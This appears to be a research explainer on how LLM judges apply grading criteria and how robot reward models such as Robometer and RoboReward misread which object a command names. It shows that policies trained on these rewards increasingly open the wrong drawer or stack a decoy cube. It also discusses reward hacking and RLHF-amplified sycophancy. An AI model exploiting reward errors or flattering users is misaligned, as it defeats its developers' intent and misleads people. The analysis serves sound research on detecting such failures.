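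The averages are more informative. Yamamoto and Kuroki compared these changes with the effect of neutral sentences, such as a request to weigh each candidate fairly. They removed any shift that applied equally to all summaries of an article, so only changes in the summaries' relative scores counted. Instructions to reweight a quality had only 1.15 times the effect of neutral sentences for Sol, and 1.96 times for Jev.

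The small change in Sol's scores could mean that Sol gave the instructions little weight. But Sol returned whole numbers while Jev's scores were continuous, so rounding may explain some of the difference. The correct amount of change is also unknown. If a summary is about as fluent as it is good overall, giving fluency more weight should hardly affect its score.

A separate experiment with Jev used an instruction to weigh a quality "exactly as heavily as you normally would" as the baseline. Asking for more weight and asking for less should move scores in opposite directions from that baseline. Part of the change was opposite, but another part, which went in the same direction for both requests, was 0.89 times as large. With the words "much more" and "much less", this ratio fell to 0.61. Jev evidently responded to the requested direction, especially when the wording was strong, but much of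 its response did not depend on the direction.

### Several criteria at once

Judges often receive many criteria together, which can also lead them to misapply a criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion for the same response can change depending on which other criteria it grades at the same time. A related problem is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. In the leaf example, a judge might rate answer B as plain because it is elegant. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had judges grade one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid such effects.

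In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave judges a much longer set of criteria, the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. Three open-weight models ranked candidate responses by how well they followed it. The researchers also scored each response on 89 specific behaviours and estimated how much weight each behaviour had in the rankings.

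The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma 3 12B's rankings. Its weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's result suggests that it failed to apply this part of the constitution. The constitution may still have had some effect, since Gemma might have favoured sycophancy even more without it. The 89 behaviours can also overlap, which makes individual weights harder to interpret.

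Some criteria are impossible to apply reliably from the response alone. If a user says "I really like this poem" and a model praises it, the praise could be sycophantic or sincere. Gaebler and colleagues dealt with this by using counterfactual probes, which work as follows:

1. The judge receives the original prompt and response.
2. It removes the user's opinion from the prompt but keeps the poem.
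3. The model under evaluation answers the new prompt.
4. The judge checks whether the assessment of the poem has changed.

They used a similar probe for discrimination, removing a job candidate's demographic details to see whether the model's recommendation changed. Unlike the reversal tests, these probes keep the grading criterion fixed and change the task given to the model under evaluation, so they test that model's behaviour rather than whether the judge applies its criteria. But they show that a judge can give a criterion full weight and still misapply it because it lacks information.

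### Should a judge follow every criterion?

A judge may be right not to apply some criteria. If a medical criterion rewards advice to call an ambulance for chest pain, the reversed criterion might reward advice to stay at home. A judge that didn't reward that advice would fail a test that requires the verdict to change when the criterion is reversed.

Whether a judge should refuse to apply the reversed criterion depends on how people will use the score. If the score will train a model that advises patients, refusing could prevent harm. But a safety team might use the same criterion to find dangerous answers and remove them. A judge that marks those answers as failing the criterion because they are bad advice would hide them from the team. Even when refusal is appropriate, an explicit objection is more useful than a score based on some other standard.

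Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by using criteria that are unusual but legitimate. For example, "prefer the plainer answer" suits a children's textbook, and "prefer the more lyrical answer" suits a nature magazine. A judge has no ethical reason to resist either. Many criteria in Omni-Reward are similarly narrow and harmless, such as whether a poem's first stanza vividly describes the cats in a picture.

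The leaf answers can then form a two-by-two test with the criteria in place of the questions:

| Criterion | Choice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the plainer answer | A or B | A |
| Prefer the more lyrical answer | A or B | B |
| Prefer the plainer answer | A or C | A |

A judge with a fixed preference for either style would fail one of the first two comparisons. The third checks whether the judge still takes the user's question into account when applying the criterion. To make the third comparison fair, the instructions should state clearly that an answer must address the question before style counts.

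People should confirm the correct answers, since even simple criteria can be ambiguous. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their examples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators disagreed about which response was better. Repeating each comparison under the same criterion, as Kim and colleagues did, would show how often the judge changes its choice by chance. The experimenter should record a judge's objection to a criterion separately from a wrong choice.

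## Do robot reward models recognise which task was requested?

A robot reward model usually receives a command of a few words, and one word can decide what counts as success. "Open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer" call for the same movement on different objects. Robometer gives very low scores when the robot does a different kind of task from the one requested, but often gives high scores when the robot does the right kind of task on the wrong object. RoboReward also gives high scores for acting on the wrong object.

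### How Robometer and RoboReward produce a score

Robometer's input is the command followed by eight frames from a video, with a special marker after each frame. Two small output networks take the main network's internal state at each marker as input. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 by assigning probabilities to ten levels and taking the average. The other estimates the probability that the task is complete. At each marker, the main network can use the command and the frames so far, but not later frames.

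The prompt that Liang and colleagues use also contains the sentence "If the robot is not performing the specified task, predict 0 progress." By that standard, a robot that opens the top drawer when told to open the middle one should score zero.

RoboReward's score from 1 to 5 describes the state at the end of the video. Lee and colleagues define the scale as follows:

| Score | State at the end of the video |
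|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right region and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

This scale gives partial credit for some near misses. In one of their examples, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would earn partial credit under a command to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot at least moved the pepper. But opening the top drawer does nothing to the middle one, so it should score about 1.

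In the drawer tests, Luo and colleagues used Robometer's success probability at the last frame. For RoboReward-8B, they averaged the five possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The resulting continuous score can reveal differences that whole numbers would hide.

### Scoring every video against every command

Liang and colleagues introduced Robometer in March 2026 and tested it with the matrix of videos and instructions described earlier. They recorded new videos at three universities so that none of the models they compared could have trained on them. The collection includes robots folding a towel, stirring a pot, unzipping a pencil case and putting bread in an oven. The matrix covered a random sample of the collection's tasks.

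Liang and colleagues summarised each matrix by dividing every score by its column total, then averaging the results along the diagonal. They describe this figure as the fraction of reward on matching pairs. It would be 1 for a perfect model. For a model that ignored the command, it would be 0.1 with ten tasks and 0.01 with a hundred. Robometer had the clearest diagonal of the models they compared.

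The diagonal average depends on how low the scores for mismatched pairs are, as well as on which score is highest. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to every matching pair in a ten-task matrix and 0.2 to every other pair. Its diagonal average is 0.31. If the other scores fall to 0.02, the average rises to 0.82, even though the matching command has the highest score in both cases. Lower scores for mismatched pairs are better for reinforcement learning, because a robot that does the wrong task should get almost no reward.

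A related test gave Robometer one command and two videos of different tasks. Robometer chose the matching video 97.6% of the time on average, and 89.8% of the time on the hardest of six video sets. A method that prompts GPT-5 mini to compare the final frames was right 65.1% of the time. Robometer was less accurate, at 82.5%, when both videos showed the same task and it had to choose the better attempt. These results come from a separate output that compares two videos, so they don't directly measure the score that a policy would train on.

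Other papers have since run similar tests. *RynnValue* (2026) repeated the matrix protocol on earlier models, using their released weights. Its own model scored 0.79 on a normalised measure of how much the matrix's diagonal stands out, and the best earlier model scored 0.67.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) needs no training on robot data. It gives a general vision-language model the video and the command, asks whether the robot completed the task, and uses the log-probability of the answer "True" as the score. The score averaged −1.68 with the right command and −5.04 with a wrong one. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006, so "True" was roughly 29 times as likely with the right command.

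The diagonal of their matrices averaged 0.420 and 0.376 for two configurations of TOPReward but only 0.149 for Robometer, which is surprisingly low given how well Robometer did in its own paper's matrix.

The difference may come partly from the calculation. Chen and colleagues rescaled each matrix until every row and every column summed to one. This cancels any factor shared by all the scores for one command or one video, much as the two-by-two design cancels a(x) and b(y). The range of the scores may also affect how sharply the diagonal stands out after rescaling, since log-probabilities can fall far below zero while Robometer's scores must lie between 0 and 1. Each of the three papers found that its own model did best, so these matrices are better evidence that the models respond to the task than of which model responds most.

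The matrix is still useful because a model can pass tests of progress without using the command. On videos of successful attempts, Robometer's scores correlated with frame order about as strongly as those of the larger open-weight version of TOPReward (0.858 and 0.864, respectively).

A reward model can score clips lower under the wrong instruction even if it never saw mismatched instructions in training. *Dream2Reward* (2026) trained a model only on successful demonstrations. The model gave successful clips from four tasks lower scores on average when they were paired with the wrong instruction than with the right one. This is evidence that the score changes with the instruction, but it is little evidence of whether the model can distinguish similar instructions.

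### Changing only the drawer

Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 simulated attempts at the drawer task under four commands. The attempts came from a starting policy and six policies trained from it. The first two columns of numbers below show Robometer's average scores. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen attempt that opened the middle drawer scored above one that opened the top drawer instead.

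| Command | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the top drawer instead | AUROC, middle above top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 | 0.583 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 | 0.698 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 | 0.673 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 | not reported |

The cup command changed both the action and the object, so we can't tell which change made the scores collapse. "Close the middle drawer" would have tested the action alone.

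The AUROC should be close to 1 when the command names the middle drawer and close to 0 when it names the top one. Instead, Robometer scored the middle-drawer attempts higher more often when the command named the top drawer than when it named the middle one.

The scores under the command to open the bottom drawer are perhaps the clearest evidence of a problem. Opening the middle or top drawer doesn't meet that command, so both groups should have scored near zero, but both scored higher than they did under the original command. A model that scored drawer-opening in general might produce this result, which merely confusing "middle" with "top" wouldn't necessarily explain.

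The AUROC of 0.19 reported earlier came from subtracting the top-drawer score from the middle-drawer score. Reversing the subtraction would give 0.81 on these attempts, but it wouldn't be a reliable fix because there is no reason to expect the same mistake with a different cabinet.

It isn't clear why the scores moved this way. Perhaps the word "middle" lowers Robometer's scores for opening any drawer, especially when they would otherwise be high. That would fit the results for the bottom drawer, but not the small drop for top-drawer attempts when the command named the top drawer.

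The two groups also differ in how far the drawers moved, which weakens the comparison. An attempt succeeds if it opens the middle drawer at least 54 mm. The top drawer starts partly open, and pulling it just over 20 mm further counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer doesn't open far enough. A model that rewarded the amount of opening would tend to score the middle-drawer attempts higher under any drawer command. Some of the top-drawer attempts may not deserve full marks even for "open the top drawer".

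This could explain why the middle-drawer attempts scored higher in all three rows, but not why their lead grew when the command named the top drawer. A cleaner test would start with every drawer closed and compare attempts that opened their drawers equally far.

RoboReward-8B also failed the test. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 4.91 out of 5, and those that opened the top drawer averaged 4.83. The difference is small, but the score for the wrong drawer is far too high. An average of 4.91 means the model put at least 91% of its probability on a score of 5, which is meant for videos that meet every requirement.

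The original command produced similar scores. On the starting policy's attempts, both groups averaged 0.95 on the 0-to-1 scale Luo and colleagues converted the scores to, or 4.8 on the original scale. RoboReward-8B therefore seems to have given nearly the maximum score for opening either drawer, whichever one the command named.

The two models may fail in different ways. When the command named another drawer, Robometer's scores changed noticeably but in the wrong direction, while RoboReward's hardly changed. Liu and colleagues' near-miss tests, described earlier, showed a similar contrast.

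### How a model can pass the matrix and fail the drawer test

A small invented matrix shows how both results can hold. This model recognises drawer-opening but can't tell one drawer from another:

| Command | Video: folds the towel | Video: opens the middle drawer | Video: opens the top drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the towel | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the middle drawer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Open the top drawer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

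The matching command gets all of the reward in the towel column but only half in each of the two drawer columns, so the diagonal average is two thirds. If the towel task were replaced with eight tasks unrelated to each other or to drawers, and the model handled all eight perfectly, its average would rise to 0.9, even though it would be no better at distinguishing the drawers.

Comparing pairs of tasks hides the problem even more. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and only one contains both drawer tasks. A model at chance on that pair and correct on all the others would average 98.9% accuracy. Robometer's 97.6% on pairs of different tasks therefore doesn't rule out a serious weakness on similar ones.

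Different tasks also often involve different objects. If only one of two videos contains a towel, a model can match "fold the towel" to the right video by detecting the towel, without working out what the robot did. This doesn't work for the drawers, because both are visible in every video. The model has to identify which drawer "middle" refers to and check whether that one moved.

Averages over a varied benchmark can also hide the problem. RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested, at 0.665 points on a five-point scale. Their benchmark mixes near-miss commands with successful videos, videos cut short and ordinary failures, so a model can do well overall and still give a nearly perfect score for opening the wrong drawer.

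The models' training may also contribute. Robometer learned partly from pairs of videos showing different tasks, which are more like the pairs in the matrix than like tasks involving two drawers in the same cabinet. RoboReward's training included near-miss commands, so a lack of them can't fully explain its failure.

### Which details do the models miss?

Robometer's scores depend on some details of the object. In Luo and colleagues' second simulated task, the instruction was to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. When the decoy was blue, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on where that cube started. When the decoy was nearly the same red, the starting position mattered more. In one arrangement with the similar red decoy, Robometer's score averaged 0.67 when the robot stacked the decoy and 0.55 when it stacked the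 correct cube.

The near-red cube's colour was 90% of the way from the blue decoy's to the target's, so the mistake could be mostly visual. Robometer might be able to connect "red" with the right part of the image but still fail to tell two similar reds apart. In the drawer task, the drawers are in clearly different places, so the difficulty is more likely to involve the meaning of "middle" or tracking which drawer moved.

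Wrong-object mistakes also occur with everyday objects that look quite different. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the command is to put an onion in a big pot, but the robot puts an egg on the pot and leaves the onion on the table. The paper concludes that RoboReward and the general models it is based on, which it compares with its own model, often rely on coarse cues about the object or action. The onion example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Liang and colleagues had also seen RoboReward give the highest score when a robot picked up the wrong object during training.

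There is some evidence that longer commands can help. Liang and colleagues scored a video of a robot making coffee by picking up a coffee pod, closing the machine's lid and placing the cup. Robometer's estimate of progress stalled and sometimes fell when the command was brief, but rose steadily when it was detailed. This suggests that Robometer can use details of the command, but it is only one example. Scoring the same video with an equally detailed description of the wrong steps would show whether the details had to be correct.

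Spatial words may be especially difficult because, unlike colour words, they describe an object in relation to others. A drawer is the middle one, for example, only in relation to the other drawers. Luo and colleagues connect their results to known weaknesses of vision-language models, citing two papers from 2023. One of these, *What's "Up" with Vision-Language Models?* by Kamath, Hessel and Chang, showed that these models struggled with simple spatial relations, such as whether one object was on or under another.

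In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models often paid little attention to word order. Such a model could confuse "the cup is on the plate" with "the plate is on the cup". They argued that ordinary training gave the models little reason to learn the difference. The models were trained to match images with captions, and the wrong captions mostly described something else, so recognising a few words was usually enough. Comparing robot videos of unrelated tasks creates much the same problem.

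Both papers tested models much older than Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model on which Robometer and RoboReward are based. Qwen3-VL may be considerably better at these tasks, so the papers suggest a possible cause of the drawer failure but don't establish it. Running TOPReward on the same videos could help identify the cause, because it can use Qwen3-VL without further training. If TOPReward distinguished the drawers, the cause would more likely be the reward models' training than the base model's understanding of "middle".

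The drawer test changes a spatial word without rearranging the others, so it provides no evidence about word order. Liang and colleagues recorded videos of the task "put the red bowl on the blue plate", which would be a good starting point for testing that. Rescoring those videos under "put the blue plate on the red bowl" would keep the same words and objects and change only what the robot should have done.

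## What happens when a policy is trained on a reward that misreads the instruction?

The policy can succeed more often at the requested task while also doing the wrong task more often. When Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using Robometer's score as the reward, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points. Wrong-object failures, in which it opened the top drawer instead, rose by 10.9 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in these failures.

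As the previous section described, Robometer scores both kinds of attempt about equally. How this scoring error affects training also depends on what else the policy does and how those other attempts score.

### Training on the drawer task

The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the policy over 5,040 attempts so as to raise the success probability that Robometer assigned at the end of an attempt. Each test attempt was scored from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, so errors in the reward model could not affect the evaluation.

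As a control, Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer opened. They also tried RoboReward-8B and Robometer's published training recipe, which combines its progress and success estimates. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
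|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

With the completion signal, the change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. Changes in individual runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points, compared with increases of 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the difference. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

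Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but only 4.8 of those points came from attempts that left the top drawer roughly where it was. Training on the completion signal instead raised success of this kind by 10.8 points.

With a second starting policy, the new successes and wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that had previously achieved very little. This policy had already trained on scores from both reward models, and it faced a different drawer layout. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had failed in ways other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

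The effect also appeared on a physical robot when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm and a matching cabinet, with 120 attempts for each kind of policy. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training. The difference between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but that increase is within the margin of error, so the trials are weaker evidence for it than for the increase in wrong-object failures.

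### How a good accuracy figure hides the problem

Developers have some reason to trust a reward model that separates successes from failures. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success rate of policies trained on it. When they trained policies on a real robot with RoboReward-8B, the success rate rose from 10% to 80% for pulling a drawer open and from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel. However, these rates don't measure what the robot did in its failed attempts.

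Robometer seems to pass the accuracy check on the drawer task, with the overall AUROC of 0.850 given in the first section. But that figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here λ is the fraction of failures that are wrong-object failures. The initial policy failed 424 times and opened the wrong drawer in 72 of those, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's near-chance AUROC of 0.539 against wrong-object failures therefore counts for much less than its 0.914 against the others:

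0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Wrong-object failures hardly affect the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success.

Something close to that happened with the second starting policy. Over nearly 21,000 attempts by that policy and its trained versions, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, meaning it usually scored those failures higher than successes. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

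*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a study of language models, also gives reasons not to rely on accuracy alone. It found that a policy can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if the scores for the policy's outputs barely differ. It also found that reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs, but not on the policy's own, trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. The second finding is a good reason to test a reward model on attempts by the policy it will train.

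### Which outcomes does training make more common?

Why would training increase wrong-object failures if Robometer scores successes slightly higher? An idealised version of reinforcement learning gives a simple answer. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

In this formula, π₀(y) is the probability that the initial policy produces attempt y, and π(y) is the probability under the new policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over attempts by the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the new policy close to the initial one, so the optimisation is weak.

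The policy that maximises this objective is:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can use the formula for π* to rewrite the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward.

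Now group the attempts by outcome, and write s for 1/β, the strength of optimisation. If p₀ is an outcome's starting share of attempts, its new share is:

new share = p₀ × (average of e^(sr) for that outcome) / (average of e^(sr) for all attempts)

When s is small, e^(sr) is approximately 1 + sr. The formula then simplifies to:

change in share ≈ s × p₀ × (mean reward for that outcome − mean reward for all attempts)

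Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if success scores higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. If agreeing responses get a higher mean reward than correcting ones, weak optimisation increases agreement. The size of the change also depends on how often the initial model agrees, and is very small if it almost never does.

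Shapira and colleagues found a similar result for best-of-N, in which an output's rank among the policy's outputs replaces its score. As N grows, the highest-ranked outputs matter more. So a developer who never trains on a faulty reward can still make the wrong outcome more likely by using that reward to choose among samples.

### Working through the drawer example

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Together with the starting shares, these figures imply a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The last two columns below apply the formula for the new share, assuming every attempt received the mean score for its outcome.

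| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | Difference from overall mean | Share at s = 1 | Share at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 23.1% | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 58.5% | 47.4% |

The low-scoring failures pull the overall mean down to 0.32, so successes and wrong-object failures both score well above it. Both outcomes become more common and the other failures less common, much as in the experiment.

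The same scores could lead to a different result with a different initial policy. Suppose a policy succeeded 75% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 20% of the time and failed in other ways 5% of the time. Its overall mean score would be about 0.61, the same as the mean for wrong-object failures, so weak optimisation would hardly change how often those failures occur. Amplification is therefore a particular risk for weak policies, which need training most.

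Using class means is an approximation, because the average of e^(sr) also depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose half of the wrong-object failures scored 0.22 and half scored 1.0. Their mean would still be 0.61, but at s = 2 their share would reach about 28%, slightly more than the share of successes, because the high-scoring half would gain more than the low-scoring half lost. When optimisation is weak, the effect of the spread is negligible.

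Luo and colleagues avoided this approximation by reweighting each attempt by its own score. They set the optimisation strength to reproduce the rise in reward seen in training. The method predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, respectively.

The formula was less accurate when they trained the second starting policy on a small classifier that had learned to recognise success from simulator labels. It predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the actual rise was 16 points. The formula is more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size. Reweighting can only change how often the policy does things it already does, whereas real training also produces new behaviour. The training algorithm also limited the size of each update instead of maximising the objective above exactly.

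### When stronger optimisation lowers success

As optimisation gets stronger, the highest-scoring attempts come to dominate the policy's behaviour. If most of those attempts are wrong-object failures, these failures eventually displace successes too.

Luo and colleagues saw this when they kept the robot policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 noise sequences for the policy to turn into movements. In one run, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on task completion succeeded 54 times, so the fixed policy could open the right drawer.

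This is the more familiar form of reward hacking. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives another example, in which a simulated robot trained on a vision-language model's scores in a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. A developer who measures success will notice a failure like that, but the same measurement would have been reassuring in the main drawer runs, where success was rising.

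Optimising less doesn't solve the problem. In the run that started from the second policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after a quarter of the training. By the end, failures had risen by 3.8 points and success by 8.4 points. Stopping early would have avoided some of the added failures but given up most of the gain in success.

### When two outcomes compete directly

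In the stacking task, the robot should stack the red cube and not the decoy. Comparing wrong-object failures with the overall mean can give the wrong prediction here, because the initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position. In one scene, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the experimenters swapped the cubes. Training can easily make the policy favour one position over the other. If the decoy is in that position, the policy will stack it in attempts where it would otherwise have stacked the target.

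The relevant comparison is therefore between decoy stacks and target stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, and when the near-red decoy was there, decoy stacks outscored target stacks. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer's scores would increase decoy stacks, and the share of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When they trained on target success instead, decoy stacks disappeared.

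They then swapped the cubes, putting the target in the position Robometer favoured. Decoy stacks now scored 0.52 on average and target stacks 0.73, which led them to predict that training would not amplify decoy stacking. Decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. The rule from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted more decoy stacks, because their average score was above the overall mean of 0.34.

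The right cube happened to be in the favoured position, so this success doesn't show that the policy or Robometer had learned to identify it. A developer who tested only this arrangement would have concluded that the reward worked well.

In the third arrangement, the target was in the first position again, but the decoy was blue in half of the training attempts. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy used the same position preference with both decoys, so training averaged the two cases, and the average favoured the target. Decoy stacks fell to zero with both colours, which means that adding easy cases to the training also changed what the policy did in the hard ones.

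### A check before training

The growth rule needs only attempts by the initial policy, so a developer can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make wrong-object failures more common.

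The comparison group is all attempts on the drawer task and the target stacks on the stacking task. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, including two that used a modified reward, described below.

| Study | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for comparison group | Predicted to grow? | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes* | 14% → 25% |
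| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, modified reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
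| Stacking, modified reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

*Prediction made after training.

All nine predictions were correct. (The two-point rise with the modified drawer reward is within the margin of error and matches the result for the completion signal.) But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and four of the five drawer studies began with the same policy. The stacking predictions are the most convincing, because Luo and colleagues made them in advance and predicted different results for different arrangements of the same objects.

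The selector experiments tested the growth rule more broadly, covering both tasks with each of two reward models, Robometer and the older LIV. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. In the 26 settings where the formula applied, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89. These experiments did not test advance prediction, because the researchers used the rise in reward from each training run to set the strength of optimisation.

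The check took 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in a training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically, or a person can label them from videos. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the initial policy on the physical robot, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given the right warning there too.

Choosing the comparison group requires some understanding of the policy, as the stacking task shows. The developer also has to anticipate the harmful outcome. If the labels had distinguished only success from failure, the low average score for all failures would have hidden the wrong-object failures.

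### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" doesn't fix the reward, because naming the top drawer raised Robometer's scores for middle-drawer attempts in the earlier tests. After subtraction, those attempts average −0.07 and the wrong-object failures average +0.02, so training on the difference would favour opening the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the video that Robometer receives. After each attempt, they did the following:

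1. They restored the simulator's state at each of the eight moments in the video.
2. They put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position.
3. They rendered the images again, leaving the robot and the named object as they were.
4. They scored the new images with Robometer under the original instruction.

If the robot opened the top drawer, the new video shows its arm moving while the top and middle drawers both stay still, so there is little visible progress to reward. If the robot opened the middle drawer, the new video still shows it opening. On the drawer task, using the new videos reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

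Training on this modified reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same results as training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the most harm, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained on the modified reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer score.

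A control confirmed that the improvement came from resetting the objects. When the experimenters re-rendered the images without resetting anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This failed on the drawer task, where successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer that far. Resetting the other drawers removes the reward for moving them without penalizing small accidental movements.

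The repair doesn't teach Robometer what "middle" means, so the person who writes the reset procedure has to specify which object the instruction names. The simulator also has to be able to put the other objects back. A real robot's camera can't show the scene with those objects put back, so Luo and colleagues trained in simulation and used the physical robot only for testing. The method would also need changes for tasks that require moving an object the instruction doesn't name, such as taking a book from the bottom of a pile.

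Another repair is to use the success classifier as the reward. Training the second starting policy on it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, the classifier had learned from 384 labelled attempts at the same task, and a general-purpose reward model is supposed to make such labelling unnecessary.

### Why Robometer did well on another task

Liang and colleagues had earlier compared Robometer and RoboReward by using each to train a general-purpose policy on a physical robot. The task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The policy succeeded 20% of the time at first. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer and 55% with the four-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the two reward models is six successes.

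The reward model also determined when an attempt counted as a success and ended. RoboReward signaled success 51 times during training, and 45 of those signals were wrong, often because the robot was handling something other than the bowl. Robometer signaled success 18 times, all correctly.

RoboReward's policy still improved from 20% to 55%, although most of the successes it was rewarded for were false. The growth rule may explain this, since real successes can become more common even when some failures score just as well. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the trained policies had wrong-object failures, so it isn't clear whether those increased too.

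In a harder, two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the full reward when the corn landed near the pot, and the robot then moved on to the lid. False rewards were more harmful in this task because they also ended practice on the first stage too soon.

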